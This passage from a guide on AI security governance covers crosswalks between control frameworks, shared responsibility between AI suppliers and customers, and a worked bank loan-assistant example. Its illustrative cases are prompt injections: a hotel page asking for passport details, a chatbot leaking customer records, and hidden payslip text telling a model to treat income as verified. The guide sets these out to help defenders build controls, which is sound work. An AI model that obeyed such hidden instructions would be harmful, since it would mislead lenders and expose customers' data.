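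Suppose the travel company's assistant reads 2,000 web pages a day, and 20 of them contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these pages still lets one through every day. Anyone who copies the link from prompt injection to input validation but leaves out the column on remaining risk could record the attack as dealt with.

Reading only the control codes can also mislead, because they can leave out most of the advice given beside them. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues list a single control, which concerns the supply chain, but in the same row they also recommend restricting access to models and data, testing continually, and establishing baselines for normal performance.

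Of the 100 controls that Kressel and colleagues list, 78 are already in NIST's moderate baseline, seven are only in the high baseline, and 15 are in no baseline. An organisation that follows the moderate baseline would therefore have 22 controls to consider adding. It also has to check whether the other 78 cover its AI systems, since a backup schedule written years ago, for example, may leave out the model. Kressel and colleagues provide interview questions for these checks.

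The SAFE-AI report dates from April 2025, and ATLAS has grown since. An attack missing from the report may have been added to ATLAS later, so SP 800-53 may still have a control for it.

### Wrong and outdated links

CoSAI (2025) is unusually open about how it linked its Risk Map to four outside frameworks. It studied the frameworks, reviewed its own descriptions of risks and controls, matched the two by concept, and compared the results with published research. This first round covered 15 risks and eight controls. CoSAI calls the method "best-effort", leaves a field empty when it is unsure, and lists known gaps. For example, ATLAS has little on policy problems such as training on data without permission, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is too general for some technical controls.

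Some links have problems that aren't on the list of gaps. These three stand out when compared with the wording in NIST's crosswalk:

| Risk Map control | Linked item | CoSAI's reason | What the item is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application access management | Measure 2.11 | Access controls and authentication | Fairness and bias |
| Training data sanitisation | Measure 2.8 | Data quality and provenance | Risks to transparency and accountability |
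| Model and data integrity management | Measure 2.3 | Verifying the integrity of data and models | Performance in conditions similar to real use |

A hospital that relied on the first link could offer a list of authorised users as evidence that its triage tool treats patients fairly. CoSAI's key to the codes also wrongly expands "MS" as Manage, whereas NIST uses it for Measure. The links date from November 2025, so users should check whether CoSAI has since corrected them.

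Other links were right when CoSAI made them but are now out of date. CoSAI's *Frameworks*, a file that records which editions the links refer to, specifies the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. In the first round, CoSAI linked its risks to seven of that edition's ten codes. Only two of the seven, LLM01 and LLM02, refer to the same entries in the 2026 edition. For example, CoSAI linked its denial-of-service risk to LLM10, which is the code for improper output handling in the 2026 edition.

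The format in the Cloud Security Alliance's *SecID* can keep the edition attached to a code by combining the publisher, document, edition and control in one identifier. The edition is optional, so whoever creates the identifier has to remember to include it.

### Merging documents instead of linking them

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead merged the advice in 52 documents into one framework, described in *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). It used quantitative and qualitative methods to reduce 7,741 recommendations to 258, which cover 34 topics in five categories: governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response.

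According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*, an organisation would need at least seven existing frameworks to cover roughly the same scope as CSET's harmonised guidance. Each recommendation in that guidance also has an "AI score", which helps readers see where guidance on AI adds to ordinary practice. The scores suit a company that already has a security programme and wants to know what to change.

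*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a follow-up guide, is more useful to someone looking for their own part of the work. It turns the recommendations into steps, sorts them by stage, such as planning or deployment, and identifies the teams most likely to carry out each one. It draws on more than 1,200 sources, collected until late 2025, and advises organisations to look for further guidance specific to their sector and use.

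Merging documents loses detail. If some of the original documents require a company to keep logs for a year and others for 90 days, a general recommendation to keep logs leaves out both periods. CSET's framework is useful for noticing that a company has no plan for logging, but for a contract or an audit, the company still has to check the document that binds it.

### Measuring whether people agree

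Keller and colleagues point out that when several people link the same documents separately, their results are inconsistent because their opinions differ. A company can measure this inconsistency by having two people independently judge the same sample of pairs.

Suppose they judge 50 pairs. Both call 12 pairs related and 28 unrelated, and they disagree on ten, with each person alone in calling five of them related. They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80 per cent, which sounds good. But most pairs are unrelated, so two people could often agree by chance. Each called 17 of the 50 pairs related, or 34 per cent, which makes the chance agreement:

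0.34² + 0.66² ≈ 0.551

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree completely:

(0.80 − 0.551) ÷ (1 − 0.551) ≈ 0.55

That is only moderate agreement, so the two people should discuss the ten disputed pairs, write down a rule for each type of dispute, and try again with a new sample before linking the rest.

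The same test works if one of the judges is a language model. But two judges can agree and both be wrong. For example, both might link "access management" to an item based on its code or title without reading what it requires. The sample should therefore include at least some pairs that an expert on both documents has already judged.

### Checking a single link

Sometimes several crosswalks exist for the same two documents. Keller and colleagues generally prefer those that NIST has made or validated, those made by the owner of the linked document, and those with relationship types. But even a good crosswalk may not suit the purpose, so the company should check any link that it intends to use as evidence. For the travel company's filter and SI-10, the check might go like this:

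| Step | The travel company's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down what the link has to show | Whether the filter's settings and log can serve as evidence for SI-10 |
| 2. Record both editions | SP 800-53, Revision 5; the filter's settings of 1 December 2026 |
| 3. Read both items in full | SI-10 requires an organisation to check the validity of the inputs it specifies. The company has specified web pages, travellers' messages and login data |
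| 4. Choose a relationship and a rationale | Subset, functional: the filter checks one of the three inputs |
| 5. Read the link in the other direction | Meeting SI-10 wouldn't guarantee a filter for web pages, because the company could have left them off its list of inputs |
| 6. Look for something the control would miss | A hotel page that tells "all guests" to email their passport details, without mentioning AI |
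| 7. Record the result and have a second person review it | "Partial evidence for SI-10: web pages only", with the date and both names |

The fourth step keeps the company from claiming too much, and the sixth gives the red team something to test. If the assistant obeys the page addressed to "all guests", the company needs another control, such as requiring approval before the assistant emails an unknown address.

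Fully checking every link in a large crosswalk would take weeks. The company can limit full checks to links that support a claim to an auditor, a customer or a regulator, and mark the others "for reference only".

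## Dividing controls between suppliers and customers

The travel company's list of 28 controls from the Risk Map shows what its assistant needs, but not how much of each control the company has to carry out. The company can't secure the servers that run its rented model, and the model's developer can't decide which employees may open passport records. Both have work to do on input validation. A shared responsibility model is a rule for dividing this work. Without one, each side may assume the other is filtering hostile text.

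Even when a supplier takes on a control, the customer has to check that the supplier carries it out. The customer should replace that control on its own list with an entry for the supplier's evidence.

### From cloud computing to AI

The idea comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent computing over the internet. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides the duties by type of service:

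- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS): the supplier runs the machines. The customer looks after operating systems, network controls, applications and data.
- Platform as a service (PaaS): the supplier also manages the operating systems. The customer looks after its applications and data.
- Software as a service (SaaS): the supplier runs the finished software, and the customer has the least to do.

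Microsoft later described AI systems in three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application, and the way people use it. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for their security. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, which require the least expertise. This is sensible advice for a small company, though Microsoft profits when companies follow it. The customer still has to manage how its staff use the product and secure the data they enter.

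Amazon Web Services sorts uses of AI by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* has five scopes:

1. Using a public AI service, such as a free chatbot.
2. Using business software with AI features.
3. Building an application on someone else's model.
4. Fine-tuning someone else's model.
5. Training a model from scratch.

The travel company is in Scope 3, where AWS recommends checking the legal terms of both the service that hosts the model and the model's provider. The scopes help a customer decide what to check, but they don't specify which party has each duty. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI.

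### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI's AI Shared Responsibility Framework, the source of the eight personas, divides an AI system into five layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Example at the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Business and Usage | Laws, policies, accepted risks and users' conduct | Deciding whether the assistant may email hotels |
| 2. AI Information | Data, and who or what may use it | Classifying passport details as confidential |
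| 3. AI Application | The product, its tools and its safety checks | Filtering web pages |
| 4. AI Platform | The services and machines that run models | Keeping customers' data separate |
| 5. AI Model Provider | The model, its training data and its documentation | Disclosing the model's known weaknesses |

Requirements pass down from the first layer. If the company decides that passport details must stay confidential, its developers have to restrict the assistant's access to them, and its platform supplier has to offer a way to do that.

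The main rule is that each activity has exactly one accountable party, though others may do the work or support it. CoSAI applies the rule in RACI-style tables covering 17 activities. For example, the application developer is accountable for securing connections to other software, the deploying organisation is responsible for doing the work, and the platform and agent suppliers give support.

CoSAI gives each of the 17 activities one accountable party, but two of the choices are doubtful. It makes the AI service provider accountable for governing the data that employees put into outside tools such as ChatGPT. The provider can't tell which pasted source code is secret, so the employer should be accountable. CoSAI also makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning. That suits a supplier that sells fine-tuning as a service, but a bank that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on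 its own servers should be accountable for the result.

### How duties move with the type of service

The next table summarises the customer's duties under CoSAI's detailed descriptions of each service type:

| Layer | Hosted software (SaaS) | Platform (PaaS) | Raw infrastructure (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and Usage | Policies and user training | All governance and compliance | All governance and compliance |
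| Information | Classifying and governing data | The same, plus privacy controls and any training data | All of the customer's data |
| Application | Settings and business rules | Design, safety systems and secure connections | The whole application |
| Platform | Choice of model, if offered, and usage limits | Choice of model and decisions on fine-tuning | Operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring |
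| Model Provider | Nothing | Evaluating models and choosing a vendor | Obtaining, licensing and deploying the model, and its safety |

CoSAI adds a fourth type, Agent-PaaS, for platforms on which customers build agents. The customer sets the agents' limits, selects their tools and decides when a person must step in. The supplier provides the software that coordinates the agents and a way to override them.

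People can disagree about which column a product belongs in. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) treats Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use models from several developers, as raw infrastructure, while CoSAI lists it as a platform. A platform supplier provides basic guardrails, but a customer on raw infrastructure has to supply all of them. Writing down who performs each task is safer than relying on the label. Most large systems combine several types of service, so the customer may need to divide the tasks separately for each component.

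### Who answers for each kind of prompt

The text that reaches a model comes from several sources, and CoSAI names a party to answer for each:

| Text | Raw infrastructure | Platform | Hosted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
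| Prompts for planning, calling tools and coordinating steps | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The travel company rents its model through a platform. The hotel's web page fits best under retrieved documents, the only row marked "shared", so the table gives no clear owner for the text that caused the leak. One workable split makes the company responsible for which sites the assistant reads and how it filters them, and the platform supplier responsible for whether any filter it sells works as described.

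The last column also needs care. If a shop uploads its refund policies to a hosted assistant, the shop knows whether they are correct, but the application developer doesn't.

### How accountability moves with an agent's autonomy

CoSAI classifies agents by how independently they act, with six levels adapted from a scale for self-driving vehicles. The examples here are invented:

| Level | What people do | Example | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
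|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carry out every action | The assistant lists hotels | User or deploying organisation |
| L1 | Start each action | It sends one email when an employee clicks | User or deploying organisation |
| L2 | Approve plans | It proposes an itinerary and books after approval | Application developer |
| L3 | Watch the agent work | It books within a budget while staff monitor it | Application developer |
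| L4 | Handle exceptions | It rebooks cancelled flights by itself | Application developer and agent platform provider |
| L5 | Review afterwards | It plans, buys and changes trips across several companies' systems | Application developer and agent platform provider |

At L4 and L5, the deploying organisation is still accountable for setting the agent's limits and the rules for intervention. At L5, CoSAI also recommends a contract clause that makes the platform provider accountable for the results of decisions across domains.

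The assignment at L2 could place too little responsibility on a careless customer. If an employee approves an itinerary with the wrong dates, the developer should be responsible for whether the screen showed the dates clearly, and the employer for the approval. The move from L1 to L2 changes little for the travel company because the company is both the developer and the deploying organisation.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead uses four scopes, ranging from agents that can only read and recommend to agents that start work on their own. Scope 2, in which a person must approve every change, resembles CoSAI's L2. The matrix focuses mainly on the controls each scope needs, such as a shut-off switch in Scope 3, so a team can use it alongside CoSAI's assignments.

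The labels are easy to mix up because CoSAI also abbreviates its five layers as L1 to L5. In a contract, "L4" could mean the platform or an agent that works alone, so "layer 4" or "autonomy level 4" is clearer.

### A prompt injection that exposes customer data

CoSAI's main example is a chatbot that serves a company's customers. A prompt injection gets past its guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties answer for different things:

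- The model provider answers for how easily its base model gives in to such attacks. It must also disclose the weaknesses it knows about in the model card, a description of the model and its limits.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart so that the damage can't spread.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the input validation and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
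- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and having a procedure for incidents.

This helps during an incident because each party can start its own repair before anyone has decided who was at fault. Suppose the chatbot needed only order numbers but could read the whole customer table, and the attacker obtained 4,000 records. The developer can restrict the chatbot to order numbers within the hour. The deploying organisation can find out why nobody had classified the table, and the model provider can add the attack to its tests. The platform provider may have nothing to repair if no other customer's data was exposed.

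The model provider's duty is the hardest to apply. Developers and their customers already dispute how much to blame the model for prompt injections, and CoSAI sets no acceptable level of susceptibility. A provider could publish a model card disclosing that the model follows hidden instructions, then claim to have met its duty. The customer needs a measurable limit, such as the maximum number of attacks that may succeed in an agreed set of 200.

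### Where the one-party rule breaks down

In CoSAI's summary matrix of the five layers and four types of service, the customer's entry is "shared" in 11 of the 20 combinations. CoSAI explains that both parties have defined, complementary duties in these cases. The one-party rule can therefore hold only for activities smaller than a layer. Chuvala makes a similar point about a company that runs its application on one supplier's platform and rents the model from another. The application's uptime and the model's availability are two activities, each with its own supplier.

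The provider's entries are harder to defend. All 20 are "provider-managed", meaning the provider owns and operates the layer. In seven of those combinations, this contradicts the customer's entry, which is "customer-owned", meaning the customer is fully accountable and the provider offers no default controls. Readers should use the detailed descriptions instead of the summary matrix. In those descriptions, an infrastructure supplier runs the machines and the customer runs the software on them.

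Two other passages name more than one accountable party. CoSAI's table of evidence lists two each for the information, application and platform layers, and in its text on autonomy, the developer and the agent platform provider share accountability at L4 and L5. An example in the article that introduced the framework suggests a way to fix this, which is to separate the activities and give each its own owner. In the example, an agent negotiates contracts with a financial firm's suppliers (CoSAI, 2026). The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the limits on what the agent may agree to, and the firm for the business rules and for when a person must step in.

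The rule is therefore most useful for checking whether an activity is too broad, which it probably is if it seems to have two accountable parties. For example, "preventing prompt injection" has several owners, but it includes narrower activities that have only one, such as "filtering the web pages that the assistant reads".

When a party fails in its duties, CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and repair to laws, contracts and company policy. That is reasonable for a voluntary document, but it means the party listed in the "accountable" column isn't necessarily the one that pays for the failure.

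### What the customer has to decide

SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) separates liability (bearing the cost) from responsibility and accountability. One company can perform a task while another answers for the result, and their contract can assign the cost separately.

The article also argues that dividing a system into layers isn't enough for agents. An agent with legitimate access to customer records and email might send the records to the wrong person. Every permission was valid, so an investigator looking for a failed control in each layer might find none. Many of the companies that SiliconANGLE covers sponsor its video arm, but the example is sound, and it leads to four questions that a customer should answer before it switches an agent on. The travel company might answer them like this:

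| Question | The travel company's answer |
|---|---|
| Who can stop the agent? | The security analyst on duty, by disabling its account, without calling a supplier |
| What will prove what happened? | A log of every tool call, stored where the agent can't change it |
| Who can reverse its actions? | The bookings manager can cancel bookings. Nobody can recall a sent email, so emails to new addresses need approval first |
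| Who decides that work can resume? | The head of customer service, after checking open bookings |

CoSAI requires that people can intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. It gives an example with five tiers of intervention, from soft guidance (T1) to emergency shutdown (T5). Chuvala uses the same labels, but there T5 means that people only audit the agent afterwards, so a company should write "emergency shutdown" in its procedures instead of "T5".

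### Evidence to ask each supplier for

CoSAI lists minimum evidence by type of supplier. The last column adds questions that the minimum leaves open:

| Supplier | CoSAI's minimum | What else to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model card, training data documents, bias evaluations, red team results, and a list of software components | Do the results apply to the version the customer uses? |
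| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type II report, summary of a penetration test, and commitments on incident response | Does the report cover the AI service, or only the older cloud services? |
| Agent platform provider | Documents on agent behaviour and the override mechanism, and a SOC 2 Type II report | When did someone last test the override, and how long did it take? |
| Provider of hosted AI software | Everything above that applies to its system | Which companies supply its model and platform? |

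The version matters because, as Chuvala points out, a model's behaviour can change between minor releases. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to request the list of components when they buy a service, and a new one after each major update. It also advises them to track whether the supplier fixes serious audit findings that could affect them.

The more autonomous an agent is, the more evidence it needs. CoSAI considers ordinary logs and a record of permitted tools sufficient for L0 and L1. It recommends testing the override every quarter at L2 and L3, and the shutdown mechanism monthly or after each deployment at L4 and L5. L5 agents also need a red-team exercise at least quarterly.

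### Writing the division into a contract

CoSAI's implementation plan starts with 30 days of planning, including a review of existing contracts. The customer adds the responsibility tables to those contracts in the following month. For contract wording, CoSAI provides only a sample prompt for asking a language model to recommend some. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) offers sample clauses, which favour the customer.

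For the contents, the Cloud Security Alliance's control STA-11 is a better checklist. It requires service agreements to cover ten subjects: the scope of the service, security requirements (including the division of responsibility), changes, logging, incidents, audit rights, termination, moving to another supplier, privacy and resilience. The travel company might sharpen five clauses like this:

| Subject | Too vague | Possible to check |
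|---|---|---|
| Scope | "An AI travel assistant" | The assistant reads listed sites, makes bookings and drafts emails. It can't open passport records |
| Division | "Security is a shared responsibility" | The supplier tests each model version against 200 agreed attacks. The company filters web pages |
| Changes | "The supplier may update the service" | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model version, or of any change in who can read or keep prompts |
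| Incidents | "Prompt notice" | The supplier gives notice within 24 hours and hands over the logs for the company's account |
| Remedy | "Reasonable efforts" | The company may leave without a fee if the supplier misses either deadline twice |

The law firm Morgan Lewis likewise recommends that the scope describe the AI's workflows, its decisions, the systems it interacts with and the guardrails that apply.

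The clause on changes deserves particular attention because a supplier can add a setting that customers need to guard before they know it exists. In June 2026, AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through Bedrock, whose customers were used to having their prompts stay with AWS. According to an openly anti-AWS article by security analysts at Securosis, customers could use the two models only if they agreed to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with possible human review. One command could turn on sharing for a whole account, and AWS's guidance on blocking it wasn't available at launch. Nobody had to use the new models, but customers still had a new setting to guard.

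A contract that divides duties between companies may not protect them from claims by the public. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. CoSAI reports that the airline had to pay the passenger $812.02. The travel company may be able to recover money from its supplier, but it should expect travellers to claim against the travel company first.

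The Cloud Security Alliance recommends reviewing these agreements at least once a year and rehearsing an incident that begins with a supplier's warning. A rehearsal could reveal, for instance, that the supplier's notices go to an employee who has left the company.

### Whether organisations know who is in charge

ISACA (2026), an association for auditors and security professionals, asked more than 3,400 of them who would ultimately be responsible if AI caused harm at their organisation. Twenty-eight per cent named the board or executives, 18 per cent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 per cent the CISO. Another 20 per cent didn't know. These answers are individuals' beliefs, so some organisations may have an owner the respondent hadn't heard of, but an owner is little help in an emergency if the security staff don't know who it is.

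The answers about stopping a system are more worrying. In CoSAI's example tiers, someone halts an agent within seconds of a safety violation. Only 32 per cent of ISACA's respondents believed that their organisation could halt an AI system within an hour, and 56 per cent didn't know how long it would take. In the full results, which ISACA released later, 12 per cent reported a documented and regularly tested process for shutdown or override.

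BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) found "limited evidence" that organisations consistently have clear owners for AI. In its 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders, 24 per cent reported having an AI governance programme. BSI sells certification and ISACA sells training, so both benefit from alarming figures. BSI also found little evidence that any one arrangement, such as appointing a chief AI officer, works better than others. A company can therefore make an existing executive responsible for AI, as long as that person has the authority to stop a system.

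### Whether suppliers accept their share

Some suppliers accept duties in principle. Microsoft operates and secures the platform behind its AI services, and shares responsibility with customers for the design, tuning and integration of models. Anthropic, Meta and IBM contributed to CoSAI's framework, which holds model providers responsible for a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, but CoSAI says the framework doesn't necessarily represent the views of all CoSAI members.

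AI vendors' contracts tend to protect the vendor more than the customer. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from TermScout, a contract analysis company, showing that 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their own liability but only 38 per cent cap the customer's. Among software-as-a-service vendors in general, 81 per cent cap their own. Law Journal Newsletters (2025), also using TermScout data, reports that only 33 per cent of AI vendors cover customers against other companies' intellectual property claims, compared with 58 per cent of the broader group. These figures describe how contracts divide the cost when protection fails, and don't measure how well vendors protect their systems.

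According to Reworked, the major AI providers refuse to guarantee accurate output, exclude indirect losses and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Suppose the travel company pays its model supplier $4,000 a month, and a leak for which the supplier is at fault costs $40 for each of 10,000 travellers:

cap: 12 × $4,000 = $48,000

loss: 10,000 × $40 = $400,000

The supplier would pay at most 12 per cent of the loss, and less if the contract treats some of the costs as indirect. A higher cap helps the customer only up to the amount the supplier can pay, and the law firm Honigman reports that insurers increasingly limit or exclude cover for AI-related losses.

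Vendors argue against firm warranties because models are probabilistic and keep changing. But they can still promise to test each version, give notice of changes and provide a working shutdown mechanism, because they control all three. Morgan Lewis sees terms slowly shifting towards buyers where AI performs critical tasks, but a small travel company may have to accept the standard contract. The company can still reduce its possible loss by not giving the assistant access to passport records.

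## A worked example: one system seen by a defender, a model developer and a regulator

The bank in this example, its supplier, the people and all the figures about them are invented, but the controls and legal requirements come from published documents.

An EU bank receives 2,000 personal loan applications a month. Its developers have built an assistant on a model that another company hosts and rents out. The assistant reads an application and the attached payslips, retrieves the bank's lending rules and the applicant's account history, and scores the applicant from 0 to 100. A loan officer then decides whether to approve the loan. The assistant carries the bank's name, and only the bank's staff use it.

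Scoring individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, though the rules for such systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk have significant implications for lenders that use AI to assess creditworthiness. The bank should check the final guidelines before arguing that part of the assistant falls outside the rules.

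Suppose an applicant adds a line of white text to a payslip, telling the assistant to treat the income as verified. The loan officer can't see the line, but the assistant reads it. The defender, the model developer and the regulator all have reason to care about this, but they need different documents.

### The bank's head of security operations

The bank is an application developer and a deployer, and under the AI Act it is also the provider of the assistant. The defender here is its head of security operations, whose job function is to watch for attacks and handle incidents. This person chooses three documents:

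- CoSAI's incident playbooks, for what to do during an attack.
- ATLAS, for what to look for.
- The AI Controls Matrix, for a list of controls with identifiers. The bank needs the instructions for application providers and the ones for customers.

The defender drops NIST's secure development guide and RAND's security levels because the bank has no training data or weights to protect. NIST's overlays have no text yet for this kind of assistant. The bank's architects used the OWASP lists before launch, and its compliance officer reads the AI Act and passes on the deadlines.

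| Identifier | Control | What it means for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-09 | Input validation | Remove or flag hidden text in payslips |
| LOG-15 | Input monitoring | Record what the assistant received |
| LOG-08 | Log sanitisation | Scrub applicants' personal data from the logs |
| LOG-05 | Log monitoring and response | Raise an alert when low incomes get high scores |
| SEF-04 | Incident response testing | Rehearse a day without the assistant |
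| SEF-08 | Breach notification | Tell those affected, and the authorities, on time |
| MDS-08 | Model integrity checks | Ask for proof that nobody has altered the model |

MDS-08 is one of 13 controls in the model security domain, which Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists among the additions in version 1.1. The Cloud Security Alliance marks ten of the 13 "Not Applicable" to customers. Under MDS-08, a customer should demand evidence of integrity controls from the application provider. The bank is its own application provider, so it has to ask the model company for that evidence.

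As an application provider, the bank has more controls to consider in this domain, such as scanning model files and verifying their signatures. The defender leaves these controls off the list for now because the model company doesn't give the bank any files.

### The model company's head of training security

The model company trains a general-purpose model and runs it for customers. Assume that the model isn't one of those with systemic risk, so the AI Act's specific security duty for such models doesn't apply. The company's head of training security protects the data, the weights and the systems that produce them, and also chooses three documents:

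- NIST's secure development guide, SP 800-218A, for the tasks.
- The AI Controls Matrix, in the version for model providers, so that customers and the company can refer to the same controls.
- RAND's security levels, to decide how strong the protection should be. The company aims for SL3 because it worries about competitors and its own staff.

CoSAI's playbooks apply to the team that runs the model for customers, and NIST's draft on misuse applies to the team that tests for dangerous uses. The draft European cybersecurity standard is for high-risk systems, and only the bank has one.

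| Identifier | Control | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| PW.3.1 | Data checks | Look for poisoning and tampering before training |
| PS.1.3 | Protection of weights | Restrict and record every access |
| MDS-01 | Training pipeline security | Secure the settings and passwords of the training systems |
| MDS-04 | Model documentation | Describe known security weaknesses |
| MDS-07 | Model hardening | Train and test on examples of hidden instructions |
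| MDS-08 | Model integrity checks | Store a new hash with every version |
| SEF-08 | Breach notification | Warn the customers affected |

The first two identifiers are from SP 800-218A, and the others are from the AI Controls Matrix.

### The official of the supervising authority

Under the AI Act, the authority that supervises a bank's finances normally also supervises its high-risk AI systems. The official's job function is inspection, which for now means checking whether the bank is ready for the high-risk rules. The official chooses:

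- The AI Act as amended in July 2026, for the requirements.
- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the AI Act leaves it in force. A data protection authority enforces the GDPR, but the official can't interpret the Act's rule on logs without it.
- ETSI's baseline standard, for questions that are more exact than the wording of the Act.

The bank can meet some of its duties under the Act by following the financial rules that already apply to it. For example, SpringLex (2024), an online copy of the Act, includes a provision under which a bank fulfils the deployer's duty to monitor a system by following financial law on internal governance. But Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* cites a European Banking Authority finding that the Act has no such provision for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, so the official has to examine these three separately.

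The official also drops ATLAS, which contains no legal requirements, and the AI Controls Matrix, which the bank follows voluntarily. The official can set aside the draft cybersecurity standard until it is final.

| Identifier | Requirement | What the official asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | Cases in which a loan officer rejected the assistant's score |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Resistance to attack | Results of tests with hidden instructions |
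| AI Act, Article 19 | Keeping logs | The logs for one application chosen by the official |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Written agreement with suppliers | The clause on what the model company must disclose |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | The assessment, dated before first use |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | The procedure, and who decides what is serious |
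| GDPR, Article 5 | Limits on personal data | The reason for each retention period |

The Article 27 assessment is on the list because deployers that evaluate creditworthiness must carry one out before use, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains.

The official has no power to inspect the model company's training systems, because the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models. The official has to get any information about the model through the bank, which is why the written agreement matters.

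### The three lists side by side

Each person has seven entries. The next table puts entries on the same subject in the same row, even if the tasks differ.

| Subject | Defender | Model company | Official | Number who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withstanding hostile input | AIS-09 | MDS-07 | Article 15(5) | 3 |
| Reporting incidents | SEF-08 | SEF-08 | Article 73 | 3 |
| Records of the system's use | LOG-15 | – | Article 19 | 2 |
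| Personal data in records | LOG-08 | – | GDPR, Article 5 | 2 |
| An unaltered model | MDS-08 | MDS-08 | – | 2 |
| Information on the model's weaknesses | – | MDS-04 | Article 25(4) | 2 |
| Alerts on odd behaviour | LOG-05 | – | – | 1 |
| Rehearsals | SEF-04 | – | – | 1 |
| Clean training data | – | PW.3.1 | – | 1 |
| Secret weights | – | PS.1.3 | – | 1 |
| A secure training pipeline | – | MDS-01 | – | 1 |
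| Human oversight | – | – | Article 14 | 1 |
| Effects on fundamental rights | – | – | Article 27 | 1 |

Two of the 13 subjects belong to all three people, four belong to two people, and seven belong to only one. These counts don't measure how much the frameworks overlap in general, because three other people with the same jobs might have chosen different entries.

The counts also depend on how the comparison is made. Matching identifiers instead of subjects would give only two matches, SEF-08 and MDS-08, neither shared by all three people. Article 15(5) covers both data poisoning and model poisoning. If these had their own rows, all three people would share three subjects, and only six would belong to just one person.

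Even when a row has entries for all three roles, each role has a different job that the others can't do. For hostile input, the defender filters payslips, the model developer trains the model to ignore hidden instructions, and the regulator examines test results.

### How the priorities differ

| | Defender | Model company | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they protect | Correct scores and applicants' files | Training data, weights and the model that every customer uses | Applicants' rights |
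| What they can change | Filters, permissions and whether the assistant runs | The data, the weights and the next version | Nothing directly, but they can demand records and order corrections |
| How quickly they must act | Within minutes or hours | Within hours for stolen weights, weeks for a new version | Within days or months |
| What counts as proof | An alert during a rehearsed attack | The same test before and after a change | Dated records, and tests that an outsider can repeat |

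Suppose an alert shows 14 applicants with low incomes and scores above 90. Their payslips all contain the same hidden line. Within an hour, the defender has stopped the assistant from reading payslips, and loan officers are scoring applicants by hand. The defender can respond this way without knowing why the model followed the line.

The model company does need to know. It tries 200 variants of the line, and the model obeys 18 of them. The company adds similar examples to its training data, and six weeks later a new version obeys three. Until then its other customers have the same weakness, so the company has to warn them long before it has a fix.

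The official must first decide whether this was a "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the definition, which covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If the bank granted nine of the 14 loans, at €15,000 each, it has €135,000 at risk. It is debatable whether that is serious harm to property for a bank, so the official might never open a case, even though this was the defender's worst incident of the year.

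The reverse can happen too. If the assistant gave women lower scores than men with the same finances, no security alert would appear, because nobody had attacked anything, but the official would treat the disparity as urgent.

Reporting deadlines can also conflict with the need to coordinate with suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to coordinate breach notices with their suppliers and agree on the technical facts before telling the public or clients. If the hidden line had made the assistant send applicants' files to a stranger, the bank would normally have 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the data protection authority. The AI Act allows 15 days for most serious incidents. If the model company is slow to reply, the bank should report what it knows and correct the details later.

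The three also want different proof. The defender is satisfied if the red team uploads a doctored payslip and an alert appears ten minutes later. The model company wants to see the drop from 18 to three, with the version numbers. The official can use both results, but only if they come with the scripts and dates. The Cloud Security Alliance also treats carrying out a control and proving it was done as separate tasks, since it publishes *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) alongside its implementation instructions for the same controls.

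### First conflict: detailed logs and data protection

LOG-15 requires the bank to log the content of everything the assistant receives, including the salaries, debts and occasional mentions of illness in loan applications. Yet under LOG-08, the Cloud Security Alliance lists users' prompts and the model's answers among the sensitive data that may need scrubbing. The defender wants full records because a hidden line may be the only trace of an attack, but anyone who stole six months of those records would have 12,000 applications.

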